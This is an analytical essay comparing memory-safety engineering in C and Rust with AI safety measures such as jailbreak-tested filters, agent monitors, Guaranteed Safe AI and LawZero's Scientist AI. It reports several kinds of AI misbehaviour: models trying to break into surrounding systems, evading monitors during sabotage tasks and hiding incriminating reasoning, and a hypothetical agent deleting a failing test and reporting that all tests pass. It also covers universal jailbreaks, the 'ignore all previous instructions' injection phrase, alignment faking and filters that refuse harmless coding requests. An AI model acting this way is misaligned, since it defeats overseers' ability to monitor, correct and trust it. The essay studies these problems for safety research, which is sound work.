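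The UK AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards with more help than an attacker would have, including the exact rules and live results from the classifiers. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

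FAR.AI, a research organisation, compared four companies' models under identical conditions in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed against attacks costing less than $300. This is consistent with the institute's result, since a model can resist attacks on one budget and still fail against experts with inside information. The comparison also shows that companies protect their models very unevenly, even though FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard includes only defences that some developers already use.

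Protection has improved quickly where companies have worked on it. Davies (2025), of the UK institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though the institute eventually broke every system it tested. More capable models were hardly more resistant, which suggests the improvement came from deliberate engineering.

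### What a false alarm rate of 0.1% means

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the filter blocks about 10,000 of them.

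The share of blocked requests that were harmful is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are therefore harmless. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number blocked out of 10 million | Share of all blocked requests that were harmful |
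|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

The rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and real rates depend on the kind of harm. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns in ordinary conversations would break its harassment policy.

A company can reasonably accept these odds if the only consequence is a refused answer, since 999 of every 1,000 harmless requests still go through. But it can't ban everyone whose request its filter blocks. Repeated blocks are better evidence of misuse, though weaker than they seem, because a toxicologist doing ordinary work may set off the filter every day.

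False alarms also fall mostly on people like the toxicologist. If 1% of requests concern chemistry and all the false alarms are among them, a filter with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks about 10% of chemistry requests. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving vetted biologists and security researchers access under looser rules. It also reviews accounts for patterns of behaviour before suspending them.

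### What filters leave unprotected

A filter covers only the kinds of misuse that its developers have named. Anthropic lists what the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block, such as ransomware, spyware and attacks on power or water systems. Their scope excludes scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though other classifiers cover some of these. This can make a model's protection uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

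Harmless and dangerous requests are especially hard to tell apart in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in code. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Translating code into a safer language is on the list of harmless uses, but a programmer who asks for help moving a C program to Rust may still occasionally get a refusal.

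Filters also leave the model's dispositions unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra filters. If the underlying model tends to deceive users or exceed its instructions, a filter for weapons questions won't change that in either version.

Developers can also build filters for a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check an agent's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it. After OpenAI changed its training, GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts in the same tests. OpenAI states that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase".

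One reason is that a capable model may be able to evade the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model sometimes evaded internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly by telling the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can do so, not that it tends to. But they matter most when training has failed and the model is working against its developers, which is the situation monitors are meant for.

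All these filters run on the company's computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without any filter, and Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. For open-weight models, removing dangerous text before pretraining gives more protection than filters do.

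## AI systems designed for safety from the start

A filter leaves the model behind it unchanged, much as a stack canary leaves a memory error in place. Programmers who want to avoid memory errors can write new components in Rust. Williams-King and colleagues want AI developers to have a comparable option, and researchers have worked out two candidates in some detail. Guaranteed Safe AI would let an AI system act only after a program had proved the action safe enough. Scientist AI would predict and explain but have no goals of its own.

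### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can't give enough assurance about powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of release. The paper compares this with bridge-building before engineers had a good theory of it. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

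A guaranteed safe system needs three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with risk limits that society has chosen.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

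Suppose an AI system controls the pump for a 1,000-litre water tank and proposes to run it for 10 minutes.

1. In the world model, the tank now contains between 700 and 720 litres, the pump delivers between 18 and 22 litres a minute, and it fails to switch off at most once in 10,000 uses.
2. The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overflow each time the pump runs.
3. The verifier calculates the worst case, $720 + 22\times 10 = 940$ litres. The tank can overflow only if the pump fails to switch off, which has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier issues a certificate and the pump runs.

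If the AI had proposed 15 minutes, the worst case would have been 1,050 litres and the verifier would have rejected the proposal. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI, because the verifier checks what it proposes. But the certificate depends on the world model. If somebody is also filling the tank with a hose that the model leaves out, the proof is still valid but the tank may overflow.

The Rust compiler is already something like a verifier whose world model is the definition of the language and whose specification is that a program never uses memory it isn't allowed to access. The same specification applies to a game and a bank's payment system, so Rust's designers had to write it only once. A general-purpose AI system would need a specification that covers whatever people ask it to do.

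### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to avoid giving AI systems goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

The system doesn't rely only on the theory that fits best. Suppose a theory with a 90% chance of being right puts the risk from a new drug at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 10% chance puts it at 50%. The combined estimate is

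$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.5\approx 5.1\%,$$

about 50 times the risk according to the better theory alone.

LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal, has since developed the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace unwanted goals to two features of current training, and their design changes both. Current training first has models imitate text by people who have goals, then rewards them for answers that people like.

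LawZero would first change the training data. If a web page contains the sentence "I must not let them switch me off", an ordinary language model learns to produce such sentences. LawZero would convert the sentence into a record that a particular author wrote it at a particular time and place, and the system would learn to explain why someone would write it. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements would be recorded as facts. If an author claims that a drug is safe, the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

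The second change is that training never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. A system trained only on a fixed set of past data gets no reward for bringing about what it predicted.

LawZero also gives an example of how the system would check its own answers. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the system puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that figure, it estimates a 30% chance that doing so would lead to a harm on its designers' list, and it also estimates the chance of the same harm if it gives no answer. If the second estimate were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the software around the system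 would withhold it.

The check on an AI agent would work the same way. When the agent proposed an action, such as deleting a database, Scientist AI would estimate how likely it was to cause harm, and ordinary software would block it if the risk was above a limit people had set.

### How far the safety proof goes

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous system:

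$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

The possible systems before training can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

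The argument for a small $R$ is that a serious, planned harm would require the system to underestimate risk on many questions in a coordinated way, which few systems would do by chance. The argument for a small $C$ is that training doesn't reward harm. The second argument seems weaker, because training can produce bad behaviour that nobody rewarded. For instance, models trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Those models were imitating bad examples, and LawZero's data conversion is meant to prevent such imitation, so the result is a reason for concern but doesn't refute the argument.

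Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden goal-seeking process could still form inside the network. Their proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or agents that developers build on top of the system. LawZero suggests that an instruction to "ignore all previous instructions" would have little effect, because the system would treat it as a record that somebody wrote those words. This is plausible but needs to be tested on a working system.

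### What LawZero and ARIA have built

LawZero had published no results from a working Scientist AI by November 2026. LawZero's *Research* describes the design and one experiment, which used existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These models could often identify with perfect accuracy which sentence researchers had disturbed in the models' internal activity. The experiment doesn't test Scientist AI, though it may matter for safety because a model that can detect such changes might also detect when it is in training. The data conversion is also unfinished, as the 2026 paper lists what it must achieve but gives no algorithm. The conversion is supposed to work on all the data that developers use for current frontier models, according to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on FAR.AI's website.

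LawZero now has much more money for this work. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and had about 40 staff a year later. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Part of the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

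The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. Its original aim, close to the 2024 proposal, was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees and so build agreement that companies should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to train specialised AI systems, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service, but companies released such AI before the demonstration was ready. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann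 concludes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time.

Some of the early projects continued. One at the University of Oxford (2025) aims to give numerical guarantees for AI in business processes, and another team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. But the main effort now goes into tools that help AI agents write proofs about software and hardware. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents and one on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

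The best-funded attempt at Guaranteed Safe AI now mostly uses AI to secure ordinary software. This could do a lot of good, including for owners of old C code, but a proof about a firewall doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it is honest.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Engineers had already shown that proofs can protect real software. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. But the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system.

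AI models now write machine-checked proofs, which removes much of that difficulty. A small trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that proof checkers are also much harder for a model to cheat than tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

But a proof can only establish what the specification asks for. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is that no item in the result may be smaller than the one before it. This program meets it:

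```python
def sort(items):
    return []      # nothing is out of order
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a model could prove that a program that loses items is correct, and the checker would be right to accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete list for "do no harm". Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it seems impossible to define morally wrong behaviour formally without listing every case, and compared the problem to writing laws without loopholes.

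Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting, such as "the tank overflows" for the pump. That works where people can agree on a short list of bad outcomes. Ammann expects people's attention to shift from proofs to specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to find gaps in them. AI can help find these gaps, but someone still has to decide whether each one matters, and a dishonest model would have a reason not to report one.

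The world model is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every future effect relevant to safety, and to be cautious where it can't be exact. This caution makes the system less useful. If the tank's sensor could show only that the tank held between 500 and 900 litres, the longest run the verifier could approve would fall from nearly 13 minutes to about four and a half. For an AI that answers email, the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read. A cautious model would have to include a possibility of harm from almost any message, so the verifier would block nearly all of them.

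Scientist AI describes harms in ordinary language instead of defining them formally, and estimates their probability. This means it cannot prove that a particular action is safe. Its estimates can only be as good as its data, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether any finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

### Competing with agents

Companies want agents because agents can carry out tasks, and a system that only answers questions may be unable to compete with them. Bengio and colleagues reply that prediction is enough for much of the most valuable work, such as proposing scientific theories and choosing experiments to test them. For tasks that require action, separate software could call the predictor repeatedly and take the steps itself, under rules that people can inspect.

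This reply is persuasive for research but less so for a task such as fixing a large program, which takes thousands of small decisions. The more of these decisions the surrounding software makes, the more the whole system becomes an agent, and the proof doesn't cover such agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, an accurate predictor could be slower or less useful than an agent.

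Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero first wants to build a tool that attaches to other companies' models, which would avoid competing with them, and might offer a completely new model later. LawZero's AI, though designed for safety from the start, would therefore first be used to add safety to existing models.

### Whether the alternative is to give up machine learning

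In online discussions of AI safety, some people argue that the real counterpart to abandoning C would be to stop using machine learning. On this view, safety measures for neural networks are like stack canaries and address randomisation in that they help but fail against a capable enough opponent, and here the opponent may be the system itself. Others say the counterpart is not building human-level AI. They would welcome at least a very long delay, but don't think it is a serious option at present.

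The argument is correct that adding more mitigations doesn't turn C into Rust. But Rust's designers removed only unchecked use of memory, and programmers could still write nearly everything they had written in C++. Nobody knows how to build a system without machine learning that can hold a conversation or write a large program, so giving up machine learning would mean losing far more than programmers lost by switching to Rust.

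The right response also depends on which part of machine learning causes the danger. If any sufficiently capable network tends to acquire goals, changing the training method will not be enough, and the argument for stopping is strong. If Bengio is right that goals come from imitating people and rewarding results, developers could keep neural networks and drop those two practices. Researchers could test this by training two equally capable networks, one with those practices and one without, and looking for signs of goals in both.

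### What Rust had

Rust made Android's code safer without making it noticeably slower. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of Scientist AI's speed. It can answer a question directly, but it gives better answers by evaluating several possible explanations and averaging over them. With 20 explanations, an answer could easily take 20 times as much computing as a direct one. That would be less than weight-sparse transformers need, but far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newest filters add.

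Android's engineers could also try Rust on a real component before committing to it. Companies can already try verified software this way, but not a general-purpose AI of either design.

Both proposals do better at working with existing systems, since a verifier or a predictor can check an agent that somebody else built. But a guardrail leaves the unsafe agent running and has to catch its mistakes, whereas Rust code in an Android phone replaces C++ that engineers would otherwise have written. The guardrail also has to read what the agent writes, so a deceptive agent could try to mislead it, much as an error in C code can corrupt a pointer that Rust code relies on. When LawZero demonstrates its guardrail, the most useful comparison would be with an ordinary classifier using the same amount of computing, on agents that are trying to hide what they are doing.

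## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The table covers the ten cases from the preceding sections, with a range where a section described several measures.

| Case | Guarantee | Cost | What had to change | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds checks in old C and C++ | Exact for the accesses they cover | 0.3% (Google's library) to about 300% (Fil-C in bad cases) | Compiler settings, sometimes source code | Google and Apple use partial checks; full checks mostly in testing |
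| Protections against exploitation | Attacks become harder; CHERI blocks every out-of-bounds access | Under 1% for canaries; about 3% of memory for tags | Compilers or chips | Canaries widespread; tags on new iPhones; CHERI barely begun |
| Rust for new code | No memory errors, if the unsafe blocks are correct | No noticeable slowdown; less time in review | New code only | Android, parts of Linux |
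| A safer C++, or rewriting | C++26 stops some errors; a rewrite in Rust stops nearly all | Very little for C++26; perhaps $1,000 a line for a rewrite | The standard, or all the old code | C++26 not yet final; rewrites of selected components |
| Safety training after pretraining | None; direct harmful requests rarely succeed | Slightly less helpful answers | The weights | Standard practice |
| Safety data in pretraining | None; missing knowledge is hard to restore | Up to 4 points on capability tests; often a new pretraining run | The training text | Some filtering; otherwise research |
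| Separating instructions from data | None from training; CaMeL enforces written rules | Little for attention gates; other methods damaged tool use | Weights, attention, or software around the model | OpenAI trains models to rank instructions; otherwise mostly research |
| Readable models | None; a partial view of the computation | 100 to 1,000 times the computing if built in; no slowdown if added later | The architecture, or nothing | Research and some audits |
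| Filters | None; fewer harmful answers get through | About 1% more computing | Software around the model | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Systems designed for safety | A proof, if its assumptions hold | Unknown | The training method or the whole system | None yet |

The strength of a measure depends little on whether it was added early or late. Google's library checks are exact, although they were added decades late. Safety data guarantees nothing, even when it is included from the start of training. Every guarantee in the table comes from a mechanical check, such as comparing an index with a length or looking up where a value came from. Measures that rely on a trained model's judgement only make failures rarer.

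Companies mostly adopted measures that required few resources or benefited them. Rust saved Android's engineers time, and filters let Anthropic sell models it would otherwise have held back. Most of the resource-intensive measures stayed in testing or research.

The table also bears on the claim that late protection for C and C++ failed. Williams-King and colleagues write that no effective defence has ever withstood further scrutiny from attackers, and they cite a 2013 survey by Szekeres and colleagues for the poor record of earlier research. Their claim fits canaries and address randomisation, but not the hardened library, whose checks an attacker can't defeat by guessing or persuasion. The library covers only part of the problem, but it is a retrofit that works. Whether language models can have anything similar depends on how closely they resemble C programs.

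### Whether the property has a definition

The library's bounds check tests whether $0 \le i < n$, and the program already has both the index $i$ and the length $n$, but no such test exists for honesty. Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether the tests pass, and the agent deletes the only failing test and replies "All tests pass". The reply is literally true. Judging it dishonest requires knowing what the user wanted to find out, whether the agent knew the deletion mattered, and when leaving something out counts as deceit.

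Without a definition, defenders tend to collect examples of what went wrong. *Security Mindset* describes yearly tests of one organisation's website that kept finding the same flaw, which let an attacker's text run as code in other people's browsers. Each time, the organisation blocked the latest attack text. The right fix was to encode the site's output so that browsers would treat it as text, but the software industry needed many examples before it understood this. Even with that experience to draw on, *Security Mindset* reports ways to make only about 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible.

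The essay argues that alignment researchers are unlikely to see many examples of each kind of failure, because the first serious one may be fatal. The incidents of 2026 include quite a few failures that did limited damage. These examples help with present models, but the concern remains for systems that could do irreparable harm.

Some safety rules for machine learning systems are nearly as exact as a bounds check. One example is "Never send a private file to an address found in a stranger's email", which CaMeL can enforce. Broad dispositions such as honesty lack an exact definition, which makes them harder to design in from the start as well as to add later. Rust's designers knew exactly which operations to exclude, but a company that started again with honesty as its main aim would still have to decide what its training should reward.

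### Whether the fault has a location

A programmer can often fix a memory error by changing one character, such as `<=` to `<`. Errors in code can also be counted, at least roughly, so an organisation can pay to have fewer of them. Williams-King and colleagues report that professional code has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 per 1,000, or about 4 bugs in the whole program instead of 6,000 to 20,000. No AI company can buy a similar reduction, because nobody can list a model's dispositions or identify the weights that produce them.

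It is less clear that this stops developers from changing a model late. The best evidence that it does comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* describes an attempt to make a model cheaper to run by letting some of its attention see only recent text. The team made the change through continued pretraining, and quality fell noticeably as texts grew longer. The team attributed this to the attention heads that look up earlier text, which had formed early in pretraining and which further training could hardly change. Leaving those heads alone would have helped, but the team thought it nearly impossible to find them all.

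A more recent experiment points the other way. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two finished models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary attention stores information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. The replacement layers use a form of linear attention, which in its simplest version adds each token to a single table of fixed size:

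$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,\qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the information from token $t$, $k_t$ determines how the table stores it, $q_t$ determines what the current position looks up, and $o_t$ is the result. With only nine ordinary layers left, the memory needed for a long text falls to about a quarter. But the table has to compress everything it stores, so details can get lost. The researchers repaired the converted model, the student, in three steps:

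1. They trained each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced.
2. They trained the whole student to match the original model's predictions on fixed text.
3. They let the student write its own continuations, and trained it towards the original model's probabilities at every token. The continuations began at 512 tokens and doubled in length, up to 32,000, whenever progress stalled.

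After 3 billion tokens of training, both students could find a fact planted in a long text as well as the originals could. The best earlier conversion method kept only 68% of the original's ability to do this. The students also kept 83% and 93% of the originals' performance in mathematical reasoning.

Raje and colleagues attribute the improvement to the third step, because training on fixed text never teaches a student to recover from its own mistakes. Shallow refusals had a similar cause, and the student that learned from a safety-pretrained teacher also retained more of its safety after corrections on its own text. MiniMax's result may therefore be due more to a weak retraining method than to a limit on what late training can do. This is uncertain because MiniMax's models are much larger and finding planted facts is easier than the tasks an agent does.

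Raje and colleagues didn't report whether refusals survived the conversion, so a developer who converted a model this way would have to repeat its safety tests. Late training can change behaviour that is spread across the weights, but nobody can confirm that a fault is gone by inspecting one place in them.

### Whether the system adapts to its tests

A C program with an overflow doesn't behave better because AddressSanitizer is running. But Williams-King and colleagues describe malware that looks for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as a small hard drive or an odd number of processor cores, and stays harmless if it finds them. Somebody wrote that malware to deceive, whereas a language model can acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever passes the test.

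Developers adapt to tests too, as Sun's account shows. An earlier MiniMax model that mixed two kinds of attention did as well on the standard tests of the time as one with ordinary attention throughout. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The team created a measure of that weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to catch up. Sun then couldn't say whether the measure still predicted real performance at an even larger scale, or whether other weaknesses remained hidden. A safety team that revises a model until it passes an alignment test has the same problem, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

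This difference does give a reason to act early. A model that recognised it was in training might pretend to be aligned so that training wouldn't change its goals. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be less likely to pick up a bad goal and then protect it in this way if it begins post-training with tendencies close to the intended ones. They didn't test the idea, and they note that little is known about how language models form goals. Memory safety has no equivalent problem, because a C or C++ program doesn't behave differently to avoid having bounds checks added later.

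### Models that last months

C++ code can stay in use for decades, which is why Android's engineers changed only how they wrote new code. AI companies replace their models much faster. According to Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K2.7 Code in June and K3 in July.

If a developer trained each release from scratch, it could fix an early design mistake within months. A company that did this every year and retired the old model would keep none of the old weights.

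In practice, many releases build on an earlier model. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and that the Chinese company Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder-Next from a model it had already pretrained. The four Kimi models before K3 each have a trillion parameters and use 32 billion of them for each token. K3 changed both numbers and the attention design. Moonshot therefore took about a year to build a new foundation, which is still very short by the standards of C++.

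Some faults can survive the complete replacement of a model. A company may reuse its training text, grading methods and tests, and a fault that comes from one of these will come back in the next model. Developers also train new models on text generated by older ones. Safety can pass from the older model to the newer one that way, and presumably bad tendencies can too. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them for as long as they want.

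Old C++ gets safer because engineers have years to find its flaws, but fast replacement may give them only a few months with a model. Its successor may have better safety training, but it also has new behaviour that nobody has observed for long.

### What is entrenched in machine learning

The chips that models run on change more slowly than the models themselves. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Researchers had most of the algorithms for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but progress was delayed because the processors of the time were poor at multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later other researchers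 did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Chipmakers have since built hardware for neural networks, which makes unusual designs relatively more expensive. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. A new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop at the time, and paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years, so chip designers had good reason to support whatever was already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to language models, where hardware tuned for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

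Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to get better at running networks with scattered nonzero weights. Progress has been slow, and graphics processors were still much better suited to solid blocks of numbers when OpenAI built its readable sparse transformers in 2025. Making networks readable through sparsity therefore depends on hardware that may never be built.

Software is easier to change. One of Sun's reasons for keeping full attention in MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, was that the software for linear attention was immature. For example, it was hard to cache the beginning of a conversation, which developers do to save work. Nine months later Moonshot released K3, in which most attention layers are linear. According to Kimi (2026), the company contributed the missing caching code to vLLM, free software for running language models. MiniMax dropped full attention in its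 M3 model in June 2026, and VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports a 15.6-fold gain in response speed. M3's attention and cache needed new code in vLLM, which was ready on launch day.

Data pipelines seem even less entrenched. Sun describes data that changes so often that an experiment on last month's mixture might give the opposite result today. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to an existing mixture without needing a new algorithm or architecture. The exception is information that ordinary text lacks, such as a label that marks each token as an instruction or as data.

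The pretraining run is the biggest obstacle to starting again. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to make each base model and about 4 billion, or 0.7% of the total, for the first stage of post-training. Companies now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, which this experiment left out, so post-training probably makes up a much larger share of their training. As that share grows, developers will be more reluctant to redo post-training too, and safety measures that come after it will look more attractive.

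### Architectures that changed because it paid

Despite these obstacles, developers have changed the transformer a good deal. In a mixture of experts, for example, a model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so only 3.7% of its parameters are active. Of the 75 models with this property on Raschka's list, 1 dates from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 55 from 2026.

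Attention has changed too. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms used in 138 models. Only 4 still rely mainly on multi-head attention, the original design, and 23 are hybrids that mix attention with linear layers. Alibaba offered a hybrid as an alternative to its main models in September 2025 and adopted the design for its main line five months later, with Qwen3.5. Large models use hybrid designs as well as small ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines hybrids from several developers with between 1.2 and 397 billion parameters.

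The collection behind these counts grew out of diagrams for Raschka's own articles, as *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* explains, so part of the rise in 2026 may reflect what Raschka chose to cover. It also counts some families several times and leaves out leading closed models such as Claude. Still, the direction is clear, and the collection includes many of the largest open models.

Developers made the changes because they benefited from them. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture, together with better data and training methods, let it use computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. MiniMax rejected a more efficient form of attention for M2 when it damaged reasoning. A safety feature that needs 100 times the computing could not spread in the same way, but one that needs little extra computing probably could, especially if it also makes agents more useful to customers who worry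 about prompt injection.

The changes have also stayed within limits. All but one of the 138 models keep some attention, and linear layers and experts still rely on the large multiplications that the chips do well. The gates that restrict attention to untrusted text fit within those limits, but weight-sparse transformers don't.

### Which differences matter most

The lack of a definition of safety for machine learning systems matters most, because a mechanical check needs one. It also weakens both views in the opening section. Williams-King and colleagues are right that safety examples can't cover every input, but C and Rust show only that early design works for a property somebody can specify. Paul Christiano's plan to align the systems that companies are building anyway also needs a way to measure success.

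AI models can be replaced faster than the Internet's routing protocol, which supports Christiano's position. The protocol is hard to change because networks with different owners all depend on it. An AI company can change its next model on its own, so a design mistake in the current one needn't last for decades. Mistakes in the chips and tests that the industry shares are the most likely to last.

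Williams-King and colleagues have the better argument about models that adapt to their tests. Replacing such a model may not help, because each new one could learn to pass the same tests, and more capable models are likely to be better at recognising them. So far, the evidence shows that models increasingly mention being tested and that some can evade monitors when told to. It doesn't show a hidden goal that survives training. If researchers found such a goal and later training couldn't remove it, models' ability to adapt to their tests would outweigh the advantage of replacing them quickly.

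Not knowing where a fault lies in a model is less of an obstacle to changing the model than to trusting it. Late training has repeatedly altered behaviour across a whole network. But a company can replace a model in a year and still be unable to show that the new one lacks the old one's faults.
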